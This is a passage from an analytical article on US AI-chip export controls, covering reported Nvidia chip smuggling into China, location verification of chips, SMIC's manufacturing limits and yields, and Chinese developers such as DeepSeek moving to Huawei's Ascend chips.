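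If the figure is right, this one network moved 33 times as many chips as William's and Mike's consignments combined. That would be more than a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, though some of the chips may have arrived after 2025. The average price is about $31,000 a chip, less than the $37,500 at which Liu valued Mike's stock, but a bulk buyer could plausibly pay less. Megaspeed's known purchases of $4.6 billion could not account for all the chips, especially as the company was renting out chips abroad. Leong's introduction to the interview with Yang likewise mentions a $7.5 billion gap that suggests other intermediaries were involved.

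Chinese financial filings lend the allegation some support. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) identified up to 764 servers and modules that companies linked to her had used to raise money, many of them at a data center in Shanghai. Reuters could not establish that they contained banned chips, but one deal suggests that some did. It covered 128 servers with 1,024 graphics processors and a combined 989 petaflops, or about 966 teraflops a chip. An H100 delivers 989 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 148 for an H20. The servers were valued at up to $450,000 each, or about $56,000 a chip, close to what the brokers in Liu's reporting charged.

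The chips may have been H800s, a version of the H100 that calculates just as fast and that Nvidia sold legally in China until October 2023. Century Litong and Nvidia did not respond to Reuters. Tencent, a minority shareholder in the data center's developer, said it had never had a commercial relationship with Megaspeed or its subsidiaries.

That explanation can't apply to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, because exporting them to China has always required a US licence. Bloomberg found loan documents in which two other companies listed Blackwell equipment at the same Shanghai site, The Business Times reported. One company had pledged a rack of 72 chips, identified by its serial number. Jensen Huang once said such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle. The documents are strong evidence that restricted chips reached China, but they cover only one rack and one server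 and don't show who brought them in.

The Information's *Alice Huang's Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips* reports, citing three people with direct knowledge, that her network recently invested in the Chinese AI developer. Its public summary doesn't name a reporter either. Even if the investors promised chips, that is not evidence that DeepSeek received any.

### Tracking the chips

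In 2024 two policy advisers proposed to the Commerce Department that Nvidia track its banned chips and disable them remotely. Liu reported that Nvidia could in theory shut down servers when customers downloaded its software updates, but no rule required it to. Nvidia had no comment.

Officials have since become more interested in location verification, as Tavenner describes. One method is to send a chip a signal from a computer in a known place and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. If the computer were in Johor Bahru, a chip that replied that quickly could not be in mainland China.

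Repeated checks like these would have detected that William's servers had left Malaysia, or at least that they had stopped responding. They would not help with rented chips, because those stay where the seller said they would be.

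## Whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's

When Chinese companies can't buy, smuggle or rent enough Nvidia chips, they have to use domestic ones. How far these can replace Nvidia's depends on how many good chips Chinese foundries can make, and on whether AI developers will train and run their models on them. By late 2026 many developers were willing, but the foundries could not keep up with their orders.

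### Fine circuits from older machines

When Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023, the analysis firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC had made its processor with a 7-nanometer process. The number labels a manufacturing generation, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area and usually a faster chip that uses less power. TSMC had produced its first 7-nanometer chip in 2018 (Fortune, 2024), so SMIC was about five years behind, but US officials had not thought a chip this advanced was possible under the controls.

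SMIC relied on foreign equipment to make it. In March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the foundry had used machines from the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. But SMIC could not get the newest lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern.

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Finer patterns generally need light with a shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines, from the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and export bans have always kept them out of China. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, SMIC has to use older machines with 193-nanometer light and compensates by exposing some chip layers several times.

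SMIC can also multiply the lines it prints. It prints a row of lines at a spacing the machine can achieve, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away except on the sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one, which halves the spacing. Repeating the process with the walls halves it again. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, inferred from a later Huawei phone chip that SMIC had started with lines 128 nanometers apart and ended with a grid spaced at about 32 nanometers.

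Every extra round takes time, usually requires more masks, and adds another chance to misalign one pattern with the next. These risks compound. If each step left 99.5% of chips unharmed, about 61% would work after 100 steps and 37% after 200.

The share of chips that work, called the yield, also falls as chips get bigger, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. This is a particular problem for large AI chips, which can be several times the size of the Mate 60's 107-square-millimeter processor. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, Lapedus quotes the consultant Sam Wang's yield estimates for three Huawei designs, a phone processor and two AI chips. The estimates range from 25% to 46% with a 7-nanometer process and from 15% to 36% with a 5-nanometer one. At a 15% yield, SMIC would have to make nearly seven chips to get one that works.

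### The 5-nanometer forecast

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was on track to mass-produce 5-nanometer chips for Huawei later that year, on new production lines in Shanghai. The story cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. Liu once covered Chinese technology for the Financial Times, but Tom's Hardware does not name the story's reporter, so it is unclear whether she wrote it.

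The paper also reported that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for comparable chips, and that its 7-nanometer yield was less than a third of TSMC's. That puts SMIC's yield below 33%, since TSMC's can't exceed 100%. Engineers who spoke to Asia Times thought a 50% yield was possible. The estimates may be for chips of different sizes, and none comes from SMIC.

The forecast was too optimistic. In October 2024 Liu cited earlier reporting in The Information that Huawei was having trouble making chips for its next phone, the Mate 70, because US rules kept it and its foundry from buying equipment and components. The phone came out late that year with another 7-nanometer chip. A Huawei laptop released in May 2025 also had a 7-nanometer chip, and TechInsights called SMIC's 5-nanometer process "elusive" at the time.

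SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in Huawei's Mate 80 phones in late 2025. In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), TechInsights judged it well short of the 5-nanometer processes at TSMC and Samsung. STEEL Team and colleagues calculated that it fits about 113 million transistors per square millimeter, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's 6-nanometer process. Their figures imply about 138 million for TSMC's 5-nanometer process, so the best process available to Huawei in late 2025 was still less dense than one it had been among the first companies to use, before the US cut it off in 2020.

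Huawei is further behind on energy use. STEEL Team and colleagues found that one of Apple's low-power cores did 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, or more than five times as much work per watt. Huawei's designs account for part of this gap, and phone processors are only a rough guide to AI chips. But a data center running thousands of inefficient chips needs much more electricity for the same work.

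SMIC can probably make still denser chips with its existing machines. STEEL Team and colleagues sketch a possible next process that would match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometer process, though they expect it to be harder to develop and more expensive than N+3.

### Did TSMC make chips for Huawei?

Some of Huawei's apparent progress may have come from chips made in Taiwan. In October 2024, Liu reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating TSMC over whether Huawei had ordered chips from it through intermediaries with other names. The department asked about AI chips and phone chips, including whether TSMC had made some of the processors in the Mate 60. TechInsights had found an SMIC chip in the phone it examined, but that could not rule out a second supplier.

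If TSMC did make AI chips for Huawei, then Huawei's early sales are a poor guide to what Chinese foundries can produce.

In a November follow-up, Liu reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that TSMC had since searched employees' emails and chip design documents, cut off several clients with suspicious orders and destroyed the wafers they had ordered. She did not report that the company had traced the orders to Huawei, or how many chips had already left its factories.

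TSMC executives told US officials that the rules were hard to apply. A foundry has to collect data on a chip's performance before accepting an order, but it usually can't measure that performance until it has made and tested the chip. Before that, it relies on the customer's figures, which the customer can understate or leave out.

The executives had an interest in making this argument. Liu reported that TSMC hoped to receive only a warning by showing how hard it is to identify suspicious clients. Earlier penalties ranged from $500,000, for a chipmaker that supplied an SMIC affiliate, to $300 million for Seagate, which sold hard drives to Huawei. Still, such clients are hard to identify, and the foundry provisions of the November 2026 rule partly address this problem.

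### From testing chips to training models

Chinese technology companies were slow to adopt the chips Huawei could make. In May 2024 Liu wrote that many of them would struggle to follow the government's buying guidance because of a "substantial performance gap" between domestic and foreign chips.

Little had changed a year later, in June 2025, when Liu reported in The Information that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were testing Huawei's AI chips but had not yet ordered large numbers. Her sources were several employees of these companies and of smaller technology firms. The companies still preferred Nvidia's chips, even though US export restrictions were making them increasingly scarce. Jensen Huang had been warning for months, in speeches and private meetings, about competition from Huawei. Liu's reporting suggested that he was exaggerating how much of the market Huawei had won by then.

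Liu's author page at The Information lists two exclusives from later in 2025 about Chinese companies adopting Chinese chips. She and Juro Osawa reported that DeepSeek had opted for Huawei chips to train some of its models. Liu also reported that Alibaba and Baidu had adopted AI chips of their own, a move described in the headline as a "Major Shift for Chinese Tech".

The DeepSeek report covers only "some models". This limit matters because slow connections, crashes and immature software do far more harm on the huge clusters that the largest models need. A developer can train a small model on relatively few chips and start again if something fails. A company could sensibly move its small models to Huawei's chips and keep its largest on Nvidia's.

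The Alibaba and Baidu story also complicates Nvidia's warning about Huawei, because Nvidia can lose Chinese customers without Huawei gaining them. But Alibaba and Baidu still need a manufacturer for their chip designs, and US rules restrict their access to TSMC too.

By June 2026 Chinese companies were buying domestic chips they had once avoided as slow and hard to program, according to the Financial Times' *Huawei's big comeback tests limits of US chip controls*. A procurement executive at a large Chinese technology company told the newspaper that almost every Chinese maker of AI chips had sold out because of demand for inference. Inference is the easier market for them to enter.

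### DeepSeek's plans

The compute shortage that Jing Yang described gives DeepSeek a strong reason to try Huawei's chips for harder work. But DeepSeek has apparently not given up on Nvidia, since Alice Huang's companies reportedly promised it Nvidia chips when they invested.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of data, and in post-training, developers refine it to follow instructions and handle particular tasks. In June 2026 a team that included Huawei and several research institutes announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on at least 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported that the team updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

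Training is much harder than inference because the chips have to exchange results continually as the model changes. But the model in Feng's account had already been through pre-training, and the account is based on a social media post by the government of Huawei's home city, Shenzhen, which wants the company to succeed.

DeepSeek's largest known order is for inference. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. That is more than two and a half times as many chips as in the biggest H20 cluster Tencent was building in 2024. DeepSeek had no plans to train models on the Ascend chips, and the schedule depended on how many Huawei could make.

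The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was more ambitious when he spoke to investors. He said training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. This fits with the Bloomberg report if the training chips are a separate order. Liang had reason to sound confident, because investors would worry about a company that depends on chips the US can cut off.

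In October The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips. The public summaries of these two stories name no reporter, and Liu's 2025 exclusive isn't enough to attribute them to her. The collaboration could matter more than any single order, because DeepSeek knows which calculations slow its models down and Huawei can design hardware to speed them up. Nvidia has long benefited from customers who write software for its chips and report what doesn't work.

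The biggest test will be DeepSeek's next model, V5, which the company plans to train on Huawei's chips, according to a Chinese newspaper report summarized in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) describes the Ascend 950 as the project's core hardware, which leaves open the possibility that DeepSeek will also use some Nvidia chips. If DeepSeek does all of V5's training on Ascend chips and the model competes with the best from other companies, it will be hard to argue that Chinese hardware is only good for inference. If V5 arrives late, or DeepSeek goes back to Nvidia for pre-training, Liu's phrase "some models" will still describe the situation well.

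### More demand than supply

The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that SMIC was expanding advanced chip production and Huawei would open dedicated manufacturing lines that year, but demand still exceeded supply. Other foundries may help meet demand. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its two most advanced processes to its domestic competitor Hua Hong. That could benefit Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer that STEEL Team and colleagues expect to supply ByteDance.

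Huawei is also trying to make up for its weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 AI processors, and Huawei says it has more total computing power and memory than Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72. This is a reasonable approach, but it takes more than five times as many chips, which Huawei is short of.

In May 2026 Huawei announced another workaround: stacking layers of circuits so that a chip can hold more transistors without shrinking them. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip unit, said the technique would not be ready for AI processors until 2030. Huawei expects to reach 295 million transistors per square millimeter in 2031, but that figure counts all the layers in the stack. Counting the same way, STEEL Team and colleagues got 460 million for an AI chip that AMD designed for 2026. Huawei's competitors already have better circuits, and they can stack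 them too.

Chinese AI chips were at least two generations behind Nvidia's best in mid-2026, according to the Financial Times. Citing Morgan Stanley data, the paper added that they were better in some respects than the chips Nvidia could sell in China. Domestic chips can therefore be a good substitute for those chips, but not for the ones Nvidia sells elsewhere.

Nvidia's argument that the controls built up its competitor looks stronger than it did when Liu described Huawei's struggles in June 2025. Customers who once only tested domestic chips now buy all that the foundries can make, and the procurement executive told the Financial Times that "products improve only when more people start to use them". But the Chinese government's purchasing rules also pushed customers towards Huawei, and Huawei began preparing long before the controls. In an internal letter in May 2019, He wrote that the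 company had spent almost a decade preparing for the possibility of losing its foreign suppliers.

The controls have also hurt Huawei badly by cutting it off from TSMC and keeping EUV machines out of China. Nikkei's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* said the controls had "effectively thwarted" China's ability to make the most advanced chips. Huawei can sell everything it produces, so extra Nvidia sales would mostly fill orders that Huawei can't, at least until its new production lines catch up with demand.

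Nvidia objects to the limits on chip sales, which send customers to Huawei. Separate rules hold down Huawei's output by restricting its access to chipmaking equipment and foreign foundries. The US can loosen the sales limits and keep the others, as it roughly did when it approved H200 sales to China. Chinese officials then kept most of those chips out. Liu reports that they did so to protect domestic chipmakers, which suggests that they share Nvidia's view that its chips would slow the growth of Chinese alternatives.
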